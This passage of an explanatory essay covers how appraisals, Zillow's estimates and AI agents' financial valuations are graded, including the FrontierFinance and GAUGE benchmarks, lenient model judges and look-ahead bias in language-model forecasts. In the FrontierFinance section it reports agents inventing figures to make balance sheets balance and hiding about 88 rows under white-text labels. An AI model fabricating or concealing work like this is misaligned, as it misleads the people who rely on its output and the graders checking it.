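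*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) measured how knowing the agreed price affects appraisals, using 8,533 homes that two appraisers valued within six months of each other. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, had taken over the homes after the borrowers defaulted. It hired the first appraiser before putting each home up for sale. The second appraiser worked for the buyer's lender and knew the agreed price. Nobody altered the homes between the two appraisals.

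| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the agreed price | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Exactly the agreed price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Below the agreed price | 55.3% | 7.3% |
| Average difference from the agreed price | −1.0% | +4.0% |

A grader who scored appraisers by how close their valuations came to the sale price would rate the second group much higher, but a program that copied the price from the contract would get a perfect score.

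The second appraisals were 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% after adjusting for rising house prices. Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2% to 8.3% in the published version of the study.

Eriksen and colleagues followed the appraisal through its steps and found that appraisers who knew the agreed price moved up towards a high price more readily than down towards a low one. An agreed price is real information about a home's value, so an appraiser could reasonably give it some weight, but that should move valuations as readily in either direction. An appraiser picks recent sales of similar homes, adjusts each price for differences such as an extra bathroom, and decides how much weight to give each sale. Appraisers who knew the agreed price used fewer comparable sales (3.8 on average, against 6.4) and made adjustments that favoured higher values.

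The clearest evidence was in how appraisers weighted comparable sales. Suppose the agreed price is 200,000 and three adjusted comparables are 185,000, 195,000 and 205,000. Their plain average is 195,000, but an appraiser who gives the highest one three-quarters of the weight and the others an eighth each gets 201,250. Appraisers who knew the agreed price nearly always weighted the comparables to get a higher figure when the plain average fell short of that price, but rarely did so when the average was already high enough. Appraisers who did not know the price showed no such jump in how often they weighted upward. *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, a later study by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), found more bias when appraisers often worked with the same loan officer or estate agent.

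Foreclosed homes are not typical, but the researchers also examined 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals and found almost the same pattern, with 92.4% at or above the agreed price. Fannie Mae also used the first appraisal to help market the home, so that appraisal may have influenced the asking price and, through it, the agreed price. The 60.6% may therefore overstate how well the appraisers did without knowing the price.

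The appraisers disagreed about a home's condition as well as its value. When they rated the same unaltered home on a standard scale, their ratings matched only 55.9% of the time. Most homes fell into two categories, so about 47% of ratings would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.17 for condition and 0.12 for quality of construction, calculated from the published tables. An AI system trained on one appraiser's descriptions would learn from inputs that a second appraiser would often dispute.

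Eriksen and colleagues recommend withholding the agreed price from appraisers and letting them report a range instead of a single value.

### Zillow's estimates of listed and unlisted homes

Automated estimates have a similar problem with asking prices. The American property website Zillow publishes an estimate, called the Zestimate, for most homes in the country. Zillow reports that the median error against the eventual sale price is about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes.

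The asking price probably explains much of this difference, because the model uses it once a home is listed, but the listing's new photographs and updated description may also contribute. The 2% error rate is the relevant one for a buyer who wants to know what a listed home will sell for, while the 7% rate is more useful to an owner who is thinking of selling or a company that wants to buy before the home is listed.

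### Zillow Offers

Zillow put its estimates to a harder test in 2018, when it began buying homes itself through its Zillow Offers business. An owner asked for an offer online, and Zillow used its models and staff to work out a price. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home, adjusted the offer for repairs and charged a fee. It then renovated the home and tried to sell it within a few months. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as an initial cash offer for eligible homes in some cities.

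An unbiased model can still lose money in this business, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 900 homes, each of which would resell for 300,000. Its estimates are too low by 30,000 for a third of them, exactly right for a third and too high by 30,000 for the rest, so the average error is zero. Owners know their own homes and can ask an estate agent, so they accept high offers more often:

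| Offer | Homes | Share who accept | Homes bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| 330,000 | 300 | 60% | 180 |

Zillow buys 300 homes at an average price of $315,000. It overpays by $15,000 a home, or $4.5 million in total, before repairs and selling costs.

Zillow still overpays slightly after taking 15,000 off every offer. Suppose owners accept 5% of the offers at 255,000, 20% of those at 285,000 and 45% of those at 315,000. Zillow buys 210 homes and overpays by an average of about 2,100 each, because the homes it overvalued make up an even larger share of its purchases. To stop overpaying, it has to either cut its offers further, and so buy fewer homes, or make its estimates more accurate.

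The effect grows with the size of the errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%. If every owner knew the home's exact value and accepted only offers above it, the accepted offers would be about 8% too high on average. With a median error of 2%, they would be 2.4% too high. The 8% figure is probably an overestimate, because inspections and human review should have reduced Zillow's errors and many owners will take a lower price for a quick sale. But most of the homes Zillow wanted to buy lacked the asking price that makes the Zestimate look so accurate.

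In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, more than twice as many as in the quarter before. On November 2 it announced it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The business lost $881 million that year.

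These losses do not show how much damage selective acceptance did. House-price growth was slowing after a record rise, and a model trained on the boom could have projected that the rise would continue. Zillow was also trying to buy many more homes, which a company can do by offering more, whatever its model estimates. Selective acceptance, a mistaken forecast and a policy of bidding high would each lead it to overpay. Separating them would require data on the offers that owners turned down and the prices those homes later sold for. If the rejected offers were too low by about as much as the accepted ones were too high, the model was unbiased and selection caused the losses. If both groups were too high, the forecast or the buying policy was responsible.

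The same records would matter to anyone grading a valuation system. In the example, a grader who looked only at the homes Zillow bought would conclude that the model overestimates by 5%, while one who looked at all 900 would find no bias. Both would be right about their own sample, but the 5% overestimate is the one that affects the company's profits.

### Rules and tests for automated valuations

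Since October 2025, American lenders have had to follow a federal quality rule when they use an automated valuation model to decide on a mortgage for someone's main home. The rule, which six agencies issued in 2024, requires lenders to have policies and controls that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. It also applies to firms that turn mortgages into securities. It would not have applied to Zillow Offers, which bought homes rather than lending against them.

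The rule sets no maximum error and lets lenders decide how to run the tests. If a lender compares its model with past appraisals, a model that reproduces the appraisers' upward bias will score better than one that gets the value right. A lender that uses sale prices instead has to make sure the model did not already have the asking or agreed price.

The rule covers any computerised model that a lender uses in this way, so it would include a language model. Eriksen and colleagues' comparison is a good way to test one, and it works better on software than on people. They needed two appraisers for each home, so some of the difference between the valuations was ordinary disagreement. A lender can give the same language model the same file several times and change only the agreed price. Suppose the model values a home at 300,000 with no price in the file, at 320,000 with a contract price of 330,000,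 and at 299,000 with a contract price of 270,000. Its valuation has moved two-thirds of the way towards the high price and barely moved towards the low one, which is the bias that Eriksen and colleagues found in people.

To measure accuracy as well, the lender needs sales from after the model's training data ends, since that data may otherwise include the prices (a form of look-ahead bias). The lender should also record the model's estimate before the home is listed, because the asking price may appear on a property website the model can search.

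## AI-built company valuations graded against one analyst or many

A share price is a poor test of a company valuation, because analysts value companies to find out whether the share price is right. Researchers therefore compare AI valuations with what professionals do. Most have relied on one expert's idea of a good valuation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) objected to this in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* and built GAUGE, a test based on the practice of many analysts.

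### One expert's rubric

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 25 tasks that each require a complete financial model, which is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts and uses the forecast to work out, for example, what the company is worth or whether it can repay a loan. Five of the tasks are DCF valuations. For each type of task, a finance professional wrote a rubric that lists the criteria and the points for each one. A spreadsheet that uses the wrong filings or has no working formulas gets zero.

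Finance professionals with two to five years of experience completed ten of the tasks. Human graders then scored their work and that of two agents, with these results in April 2026:

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCF valuation of AutoZone | 88.6% | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| DCF valuation of Thor | 85.0% | 70.5% | 61.1% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
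| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to fix | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The professionals' lead over Opus 4.6 is clear, but their lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did better than the professionals on three of the ten tasks. The professionals' average lead over it was 6.3 points, with a standard error of 3.5, and one task, on the company Rackspace, accounts for almost half of that lead.

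The graders also differed, with a finance expert scoring the professionals' work and a team of trained data annotators, supervised by a finance analyst, scoring the agents' work. Krumdick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between the annotators' scores and the lead expert's, but, as in Ashton's study of auditors, correlation doesn't measure whether one grader scores consistently higher than another. If the annotators had been six points stricter than the expert on every spreadsheet, the correlation would have been perfect and GPT-5.4 would have been as good as the professionals.

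The professionals' spreadsheets worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic. For example, some held a cost at a fixed percentage of sales when the past figures showed a trend. The agents were good at finding information but bad at building spreadsheets. They typed in numbers where formulas belonged and invented figures to make balance sheets balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text, to imitate a function that the spreadsheet program already had.

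These tasks leave less room for judgment than a real valuation. The instructions for one buyout fix the offer price, the interest rates, the tax rate and the multiple of profit at which the buyer will eventually sell. The professionals and the agents also had the rubric in advance, so a professional who disagreed with the rubric's author knew which answer would earn the points.

### Model judges

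Grading one of these spreadsheets took an expert more than two and a half hours, so Krumdick and colleagues tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge. When it had only a general description of good and bad work, its scores correlated at 0.20 with the human graders' scores. With the detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the model's scores still accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the human scores.

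The judge's scores were also too high. Across all 25 tasks, they averaged 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 83.0% for Opus 4.6. Comparing that 83.0% with the professionals' 77.2% would wrongly suggest that Opus 4.6 had beaten them, since the human graders put it 15 points behind.

Experts don't always agree on how to apply a rubric either. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) collected 1,100 finance and law questions from 182 professionals, who wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each and tried to make them clear enough that most readers would apply them the same way. On 101 of the questions, two experts separately marked which criteria the AI's answers met, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. If the answers met half of the criteria, that corresponds to the same verdict on about 79% of them. The two best model judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, so they agreed with the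 experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. That is weak evidence that they would have written the same ones, since approving a sensible criterion is much easier than thinking of it.

The best score on *PRBench*'s hard finance questions in November 2025 was 0.39 out of 1, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The hard questions were the half on which the tested models had done worst, and the best score on all 600 finance questions was higher, at 0.51. Both scores are now a year old.

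*MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), a newer test of financial spreadsheets, reports that agents still fail most tasks, even though its model judge misses mistakes more often than it reports false ones. The agents' scores are much closer together than their pass rates. Many of the criteria concern structure or format, and a spreadsheet can meet those and still fail the task.

A lenient judge can still rank agents correctly if it is equally lenient to all of them. Suppose agent A gets 60% of the items right and agent B gets 55%. The judge accepts 90% of the right items from both, but it also accepts 20% of A's wrong items and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The scores come out in the wrong order:

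A: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62%

B: 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 40% = 67.5%

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found differences of this kind outside finance. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when one model wrote the answers, but only 9 points higher when another did. A researcher who measures a judge's errors on one agent therefore can't safely use that measurement to correct another agent's score.

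### Professionals graded against each other

Lu and colleagues obtained 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had built for commercial work. In 65 cases, two or three analysts had independently valued the same company. The researchers treated one workbook as the answer key and graded another against it, then swapped them. They compared up to nine quantities and calculated the share that matched within a set tolerance, such as 5% for forecast revenue, 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for the discount rate.

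In the 108 directed pairs with enough figures to compare, the median score was 0.33. Each comparison counts twice because of the swap, so there were really about 54. Tripling the tolerances raised the median to 0.67, and quadrupling them raised it to 0.80, though a third of the pairs were still below 0.70. Agreement was highest on quantities that an analyst can look up:

| Quantity | Within the tolerance | Within three times the tolerance |
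|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate (the yield on government bonds) | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Extra return that shareholders require over the risk-free rate | 42% | 81% |
| Long-run growth rate | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate (WACC) | 13% | 56% |

Two analysts' discount rates for the same company differed by a median of 1.47 percentage points, almost the same as the gap between 8% and 9.5% in the first chapter's example. Their values per share differed by a median of 25%, although that figure comes from only 17 pairs of workbooks.

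Some of this disagreement doesn't come from judgment. A third of the pairs disagreed on the risk-free rate, even though anyone can look up a government bond yield, so the analysts probably worked on different dates or chose bonds of different maturities. Pairs that used the same year's accounts also had a median score of 0.33, but those workbooks could still be months apart. Some workbooks may also be bad. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that dates, purposes and quality all contribute, and that the comparison doesn't show which analyst was right.

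Professionals averaged 77.2% on *FrontierFinance*, so the 0.33 is also not the score that a second professional would get there. That rubric gives many points for sources, formulas and layout, and the professionals had read it beforehand. The comparison is good evidence against marking a discount rate by its distance from one analyst's figure, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

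### How GAUGE scores a valuation

Each of GAUGE's 196 tasks provides three years of a company's accounts, its share price and little else. The agent has to produce a workbook with a five-year forecast and a valuation, a short investment memo and a file listing the source of each assumption. It has no internet access. Up to 56 items then determine the score:

- Software checks 29 items that have a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances and whether the forecasts contain working formulas.
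- A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades 23 items against written descriptions, such as whether the revenue forecast reflects what drives the business. It votes five times on each.
- Numerical rules cover the other four, including the discount rate.

A fail earns 0 points, a pass 60 and excellent work 100. The software checks can earn at most 60, because a requirement such as a balanced balance sheet can be met but not exceeded. GAUGE leaves out items that don't apply to the company and averages the rest within five groups.

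Some mistakes make a workbook useless however good the rest is, so eight of them cap the total score. An unbalanced balance sheet limits the score to 40, and using information from after the valuation date limits it to 35. In July 2026, the model DeepSeek v4-flash produced a workbook on the telephone company Verizon that passed 96% of the items scored. But the forecast assets differed from liabilities plus equity by more than 20% in every year, and by as much as $96 billion. The workbook's own sheet of checks marked each of those years "FAIL". The workbook also valued the shares at $108.57, while the memo gave a range of about $35 to $42. The cap lowered the score from 69.6 to 40.

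For the discount rate, GAUGE uses a practice range, which is the overlap of two ranges. The first covers the rates in all the workbooks for the same industry, after dropping the lowest and highest tenth. The second extends 3.74 percentage points either side of the rate in one analyst's workbook on the company itself. In the earlier comparison, nine in ten pairs of analysts were no more than 3.74 points apart.

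Claude Fable 5's workbook on the industrial company Emerson shows how an agent gets to a rate. It put the return that shareholders require at 9.75% and the after-tax cost of debt at 3.6%, with equity making up 85.4% of the money:

0.854 × 9.75% + 0.146 × 3.6% = 8.85%

Suppose the industry range runs from 7.5% to 11% and the reference analyst used 9%. The analyst's range is 5.26% to 12.74%, so the overlap is the whole industry range. A rate of 8.85% falls within it and earns 100 points. A rate just outside can still earn 60, because GAUGE extends the range by half its width on each side. The extended range runs from 5.75% to 12.75%, so a rate of 12% would pass and 13% would fail.

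This range of discount rates allows very different valuations. The asset in the first chapter's example would be worth 1,818 at 7.5% and 1,111 at 11%, so one agent could value it 64% higher than another and both would get full marks for the discount rate.

The reference analyst can still affect the result. If that analyst had used 6.5%, the range would end at 10.24%, and an agent with a rate of 10.5% would get 60 points instead of 100.

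### Testing the test

A test of valuation skill should give experienced analysts higher scores than students. Lu and colleagues gave 55 people three tasks each and the same information as the agents. The 12 senior analysts averaged 88.3, the 18 junior analysts 66.0 and the 25 finance students 43.2. Every senior analyst outscored every junior analyst, with the lowest senior score at 83.8 and the highest junior score at 76.6.

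This is good evidence that GAUGE measures something analysts learn with experience, though that could include the conventions of a particular group. The participants came from the same commercial network that supplied the workbooks, and the researchers relied on that network to identify who was senior.

The researchers also tested the industry ranges on companies they had left out when calculating them. The ranges contained 80.8% of the values that professionals had used for those companies. That is about what one would expect, since a range without the lowest and highest tenth contains 80% of the values that went into it. A more demanding test is whether the ranges exclude values that professionals don't use. The researchers therefore moved each professional's figure up and down by one, two and three times the typical disagreement between analysts. For discount rates, the results were:

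| Shift in the discount rate | Share of shifted rates outside the range |
|---|---|
| 1.47 points | 29% |
| 2.94 points | 58% |
| 4.41 points | 80% |

Raising a discount rate of 8% by 2.94 percentage points would cut the value of the asset in the first chapter by a third, yet 42% of rates shifted that far still fell within the ranges. The actual scoring is somewhat stricter because it also uses the reference analyst's rate.

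The model judge seems reliable on average. It gave the same mark as a consensus of experts in 86.7% of 460 cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 89.4%. On valuation items, its agreement with the consensus fell to 82.9%. Lu and colleagues received only summary figures from this comparison, so they could not examine the individual disagreements.

Because Anthropic makes both the judge and the two highest-scoring agents, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol regrade 96 workbooks from eight agents. It gave the same mark as the original judge 73.5% of the time and scored the items it judged about five points lower. The gap was almost the same for Anthropic's models as for the others, and GPT-5.6-sol also ranked Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of itself. These results make favouritism unlikely, but both judges could still share a weakness, such as overrating confident memos. The five-point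 gap also means that an agent's score depends noticeably on the choice of judge.

### Results for 24 agents in July 2026

Each agent attempted 48 of the tasks between 16 and 23 July 2026. This table compares some of the agents with the human participants. An attempt that produced no usable workbook scores zero, and the other columns cover only completed attempts.

| | Score | Construction items passed | Judgment items passed | Workbooks with a score ceiling |
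|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
| Students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6 | 92% | 68% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.5 | 86% | 73% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 80% | 53% | 54% |

All 24 agents passed a larger share of construction items than judgment items, by a median of 26 percentage points. The real gap is probably wider because ten of the judgment items are software checks, and some only test whether the agent copied the company's past figures correctly.

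The comparison between agents and people has a serious problem, because the published rules can't produce the human scores. A software check earns at most 60 points, so a flawless workbook on an ordinary company would score about 79 (a few points more for a bank, because fewer of the checks apply). The senior analysts averaged 88.3, even though 17% of their workbooks had a ceiling of 60 or less. Claude Fable 5 also scored almost 13 points lower than the junior analysts, although it passed more construction items and many more judgment items and ran into a ceiling far less often. More "excellent" marks for the juniors could explain part of that gap.

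The agents' scores do fit the rules, so the people and the agents may have been scored on different scales. One of the paper's worked examples mentions a software check that could have earned the top mark, which suggests that more than one version of the rules existed. The order of seniors, juniors and students should still hold, since the same scale presumably applied to all of them. But the finding that all 12 seniors and 15 of the 18 juniors beat the best agent is doubtful. The pass rates are safer to compare, and Claude Fable 5's pass rate on judgment falls between those of the juniors and the seniors.

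The conditions also favoured the people, who took a median of 200 to 273 minutes per attempt, depending on the group, while the agents had a limit of 30. Lu and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. They could not do so for Claude Fable 5, so part of its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 may come from reasoning. Limiting reasoning may well harm judgment more than construction, so the 26-point gap could be smaller in normal use. The test did not include newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra used in the courier simulation.

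Each agent also attempted each task only once. The average over 48 tasks is still fairly stable, and Claude Fable 5 stayed first almost every time the researchers resampled the tasks. But one attempt per company doesn't show whether an agent would value that company the same way twice. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave an older OpenAI coding model the same statistical task 20 times. Eight of the programs it wrote did about as well as middling human experts, three did not run, and two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. A client who needs one valuation would care about that variation as well as the average.

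### What the agents got wrong

The agents did best where the same method works for every company. They defined cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but only 2% of the relevant workbooks separated the spending that keeps a business running from the spending that expands it. Only 9% tested how the valuation would change with something specific to the business, such as prices or sales volumes.

The 9% is partly a result of how the task was written. Claude Fable 5's workbook on Emerson tested different discount rates and long-run growth rates, and the judge gave it zero for that item in all five votes because neither rate is specific to the business. Yet Lu and colleagues say the instructions had suggested those two rates as an example. The lack of a business-specific test is still a weakness in the valuation, but it is poor evidence of bad judgment when the model was following the example it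 was given.

Of the agents' 532 discount rates, 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in 120 professional workbooks. This suggests that the agents often picked a plausible rate rather than working one out. But the analysts who built those workbooks could look up bond yields and share price movements, while the agents had to rely on memory, and a round number may be the honest choice without that data. The 55 people in the study would be a fairer comparison, as they had no market data either.

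The agents ranked companies by discount rate about as well as a second analyst would have. The rank correlation between their rates and those in the reference workbooks was 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.38 between two analysts' rates for the same companies. A correlation of 0.38 is a low standard, since it means professionals often disagree about which of two companies is riskier.

Lu and colleagues then tried to correct the weakness by fine-tuning a model on 146 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at valuing other companies. On 15 test tasks, the model's valuation score rose by 8.4 points, mostly on items with numerical rules, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9. The overall score changed by −0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to +2.0. Giving a model a table of typical assumptions for the industry raised its score for valuation judgment by 4.0 points.

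The researchers conclude that the model learned from training the range professionals' numbers fall in, but not how to derive them. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that training can't improve judgment. The researchers selected the 146 attempts by their scores on the software checks, which didn't favour attempts with better judgment.

### What a practice range rewards

An agent can nearly always get full marks for the discount rate by reporting the middle of the industry's range, without learning anything about the company. Grading against a range therefore catches rates that no professional would use, but it can't distinguish a careful estimate from one that takes the middle by default.

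A range of analysts' values can also reflect a mistake that a whole industry's analysts share, and an agent that avoided the mistake would lose marks. Rating agencies shared such a mistake when they agreed on AAA ratings for CDOs. Lu and colleagues accept this and claim only that a value inside the range is defensible because professionals use it.

GAUGE also depends on single analysts more than its purpose suggests. Only the discount rate is graded against a range drawn from many analysts' workbooks. Under another numerical rule, the agent gets full marks if its forecast profit margin is within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of the margin in a single reference workbook. Under another, its ratios of value to earnings must be within 20% of those in the same workbook. The median gap between two professionals' values per share was 25%, so a typical second analyst who used the same earnings figure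 would miss full marks on that ratio.

The practice range has little effect on the total score. Moving from a failing discount rate to full marks adds about 2.5 points for an ordinary company. When the researchers left out all four numerical rules, the ranking of the agents hardly changed (its rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.965). Leaving out the items graded by the model judge changed it far more (0.683). Most of what GAUGE shows about the agents' judgment therefore comes from Claude Opus 4.8 applying one written rubric, which is closer to *FrontierFinance*'s method than the argument about many analysts would suggest.

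None of these tests compares forecasts with actual results. GAUGE could, because its workbooks forecast each company's revenue and profits for five years, and the companies will soon report results for the first year. This comparison would test the professionals as well as the agents. It could show whether forecasts closer to the reference workbook's are more accurate, but not which discount rate was right.

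## Language-model forecasts tested on outcomes the model may already know

A grader can check a forecast of a company's profits, or of a default, against what later happened, but a language model's training text may already include the outcome. A model trained on text up to the end of 2023 has been exposed to a great deal about how 2020 turned out, so its "forecast" for 2020 may be partly recalled. The same look-ahead bias affected the machine-learned insurance reserves, but it is harder to remove here because outsiders rarely know exactly what text a language model was trained on.

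### GPT-4 and anonymous accounts

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the balance sheets and income statements of American companies without names or dates. The model had to predict whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. The instructions led it through an analyst's usual steps: note what has changed, calculate financial ratios, interpret them and then decide. These are the results for companies that at least three analysts followed:

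| | Directions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.35% |
| GPT-4, simple instruction | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within a month of the previous results | 52.71% |
| Analysts, four to six months after them | 56.58% |
| Assuming last year's direction continues | 49.11% |

GPT-4's lead over the analysts exaggerates its skill. Earnings rose in about 55% of cases, so anyone who always answered "rise" would have beaten the analysts' first forecasts. Analysts forecast an amount, and reducing it to a direction discards most of the information in their forecast. GPT-4 beat a constant answer of "rise" by five percentage points, which is a better measure of its skill.

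Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was relying on memorized data by asking it to name the company behind each set of accounts. It was right in 0.07% of 10,000 cases, and mostly guessed famous names such as Tesla and Amazon. It got the year right 3% of the time. Its forecasting accuracy also fell sharply in 2008–2009 and 2020, when memorized information about the crises should have helped.

A much smaller neural network, trained only on the previous five years' accounts, was right 60.45% of the time in the full sample, against 60.31% for GPT-4. This is also reassuring because it shows that 60% was achievable without any memory of the outcomes, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used none. For 2023 earnings, which companies published after GPT-4's training data ended, the network scored 59.10% and GPT-4 scored 58.96%, which is a good result but covers only one year.

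The study's figures are provisional, though a revision would not necessarily overturn its findings. Nikolaev withdrew the latest version of the preprint in February 2025, and the publisher of a policy brief by Kim and colleagues temporarily took the brief down for revision at the author's request.

Later work has been more sceptical of such forecasts in general. Levy's *Caution Ahead*, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026, attributes much of AI's apparent superiority in finance and accounting to look-ahead bias and other artefacts. It also finds that language models reason poorly about numbers, which counts against any explanation of GPT-4's results that relies on its skill with ratios.

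Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested newer models on 598 earnings announcements by large American companies. The models had to predict whether the share price would beat the market when the results came out. Given only the company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 59.2% of announcements from before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those from after it. The difference has a standard error of at least 4 points with a sample this size, so the 5.9-point drop could be due to chance. Still, the 59.2% is close to the accuracy GPT-4 achieved on a different task, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it without seeing any accounts.

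### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, turned this kind of question into a general test. They give a model a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether some quantity went up or down. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Instead of looking only at the answer, they read off the probability that the model assigns to each word:

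recall = P(up) + P(down)

A recall of 1 means the model gives a direction, and 0 means it answers that it does not know. Since the question contains no news or accounts, any direction the model gives must come from its training.

Researchers might ask a model to read the transcript of Amazon's April 30, 2020 call with investors and predict the company's capital spending (on things like warehouses and data centres) two quarters later. Gao and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B about that later quarter without giving it the transcript, and it assigned a probability of about 97% to "up". Spending had risen from 5.5% of assets to 9.0%, so a correct forecast from the transcript would be poor evidence that the model had understood the transcript.

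The model may not use what it remembers, however. When it did get an excerpt from the Amazon transcript, it predicted only a slight increase. Gao and colleagues therefore run a second test, a regression that estimates whether forecasts work better where recall is high:

outcome = *a* × forecast + *b* × recall + *c* × (forecast × recall)

If memory improves the forecasts, *c* should be positive. The test used 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023, which the model had classified as bad, neutral or good for a company's shares. Each step up that scale was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher on average. The effect was 0.14 points where recall was zero and 0.30 where it was complete. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the effect by 32% of its average. For forecasts of capital spending, the corresponding increase was 12%.

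Recall dropped sharply at the training cutoff, which is convincing evidence that it comes from training. Before the cutoff, about 23% of the headline cases had a recall of at least 0.95. In 2024, just after the cutoff, none of the 7,806 cases reached 0.0001.

But high recall isn't necessarily accurate. In the half of the data with higher recall, average returns differed by about 0.6 percentage points between days when the model confidently answered "up" and days when it confidently answered "down". Daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points, so if they follow a bell curve, the confident answers were right only about 53% of the time. Many of those answers may have been guesses based on how the company was doing generally.

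The positive *c* could also reflect press coverage. Recall should be highest for heavily covered events, and headlines about those events may move prices more whether or not a model remembers them. Gao and colleagues' observation that *c* was no longer significant after the cutoff does not rule this out, because recall hardly varied by then and neither effect could have shown up in the data. A better check would test whether the forecasts also work unusually well for heavily covered events after the cutoff.

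Memory clearly did not account for all of the predictive power, because the headline forecasts still predicted returns in 2024. The effect that year was 0.44 points per step, twice the earlier average. For capital spending, average recall never exceeded about 0.05, so by the regression's estimate, recall added less than 5% to the average effect.

A model's memory can also affect work that doesn't look like forecasting. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), GPT scored how much competition companies faced, and the researchers used the scores to predict earnings. The predictions were more accurate when GPT was told what the scores were for, but only for periods before its training cutoff. An accountant would normally expect an AI system to do better when told the purpose of a task, and a backtest on data from before the cutoff would seem to confirm this.

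### What anonymising removes

Removing names is the easiest remedy, and it works better for tables of figures than for text. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models can often work out the company and date from the rest of a document. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested two methods on earnings-call transcripts. When ordinary software replaced names, dates and numbers with labels, GPT-4o-mini still identified 67% of the companies. When a language model did the anonymizing and also rewrote the text, the share fell to 9%.

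Wu and colleagues then asked what else the anonymising had removed. They had GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimate the probability that S&P would downgrade the company within a year. The 2,488 transcripts in their main sample all date from after the model's October 2023 cutoff, so it could not have remembered the downgrades. When the model read the original text, an estimate one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1 percentage point increase in the probability of a downgrade. When it read the anonymised versions, the increase was 4.7 or 4.9 points. The anonymised estimate added no detectable predictive information once Wu and colleagues controlled for the original one.

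Anonymising a passage can remove information needed to interpret it. "FIRM_1 will close NUMBER_1 shops" could describe a chain of 5,000 shops closing ten weak ones or a chain of twelve closing nearly all of them. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the lost signal than keeping the names of places. The model sometimes cited different evidence after anonymising, but more than half of the loss came from passages that it still cited but interpreted differently.

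Wu and colleagues also added transcripts from the year before the cutoff to test whether the model remembered downgrades. If it did, the original scores should have predicted downgrades better in that year, but the estimated difference was −0.5 points. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, so memory could still have contributed up to roughly 3 points of an effect of about 6.

Researchers often take the gap between named and anonymised results as a measure of look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues' results show why that can be wrong. Suppose a model predicts downgrades with these accuracies:

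| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| With names | 68% | 63% |
| Anonymised | 60% | 60% |

The model can't remember outcomes from after its cutoff, so the 3-point gap in that period comes from useful information that the anonymising removed. If that loss also accounts for 3 points before the cutoff, memory explains only the other 5 of the 8 points in the first column. This assumes the two periods were otherwise alike.

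The evidence that a model is relying on memory also varies by task. Wang found that when an agent based on Google's Gemini was given the company's name, it earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% after it. That drop suggests memory much more strongly than any result in the downgrade study.

### Earlier models and later outcomes

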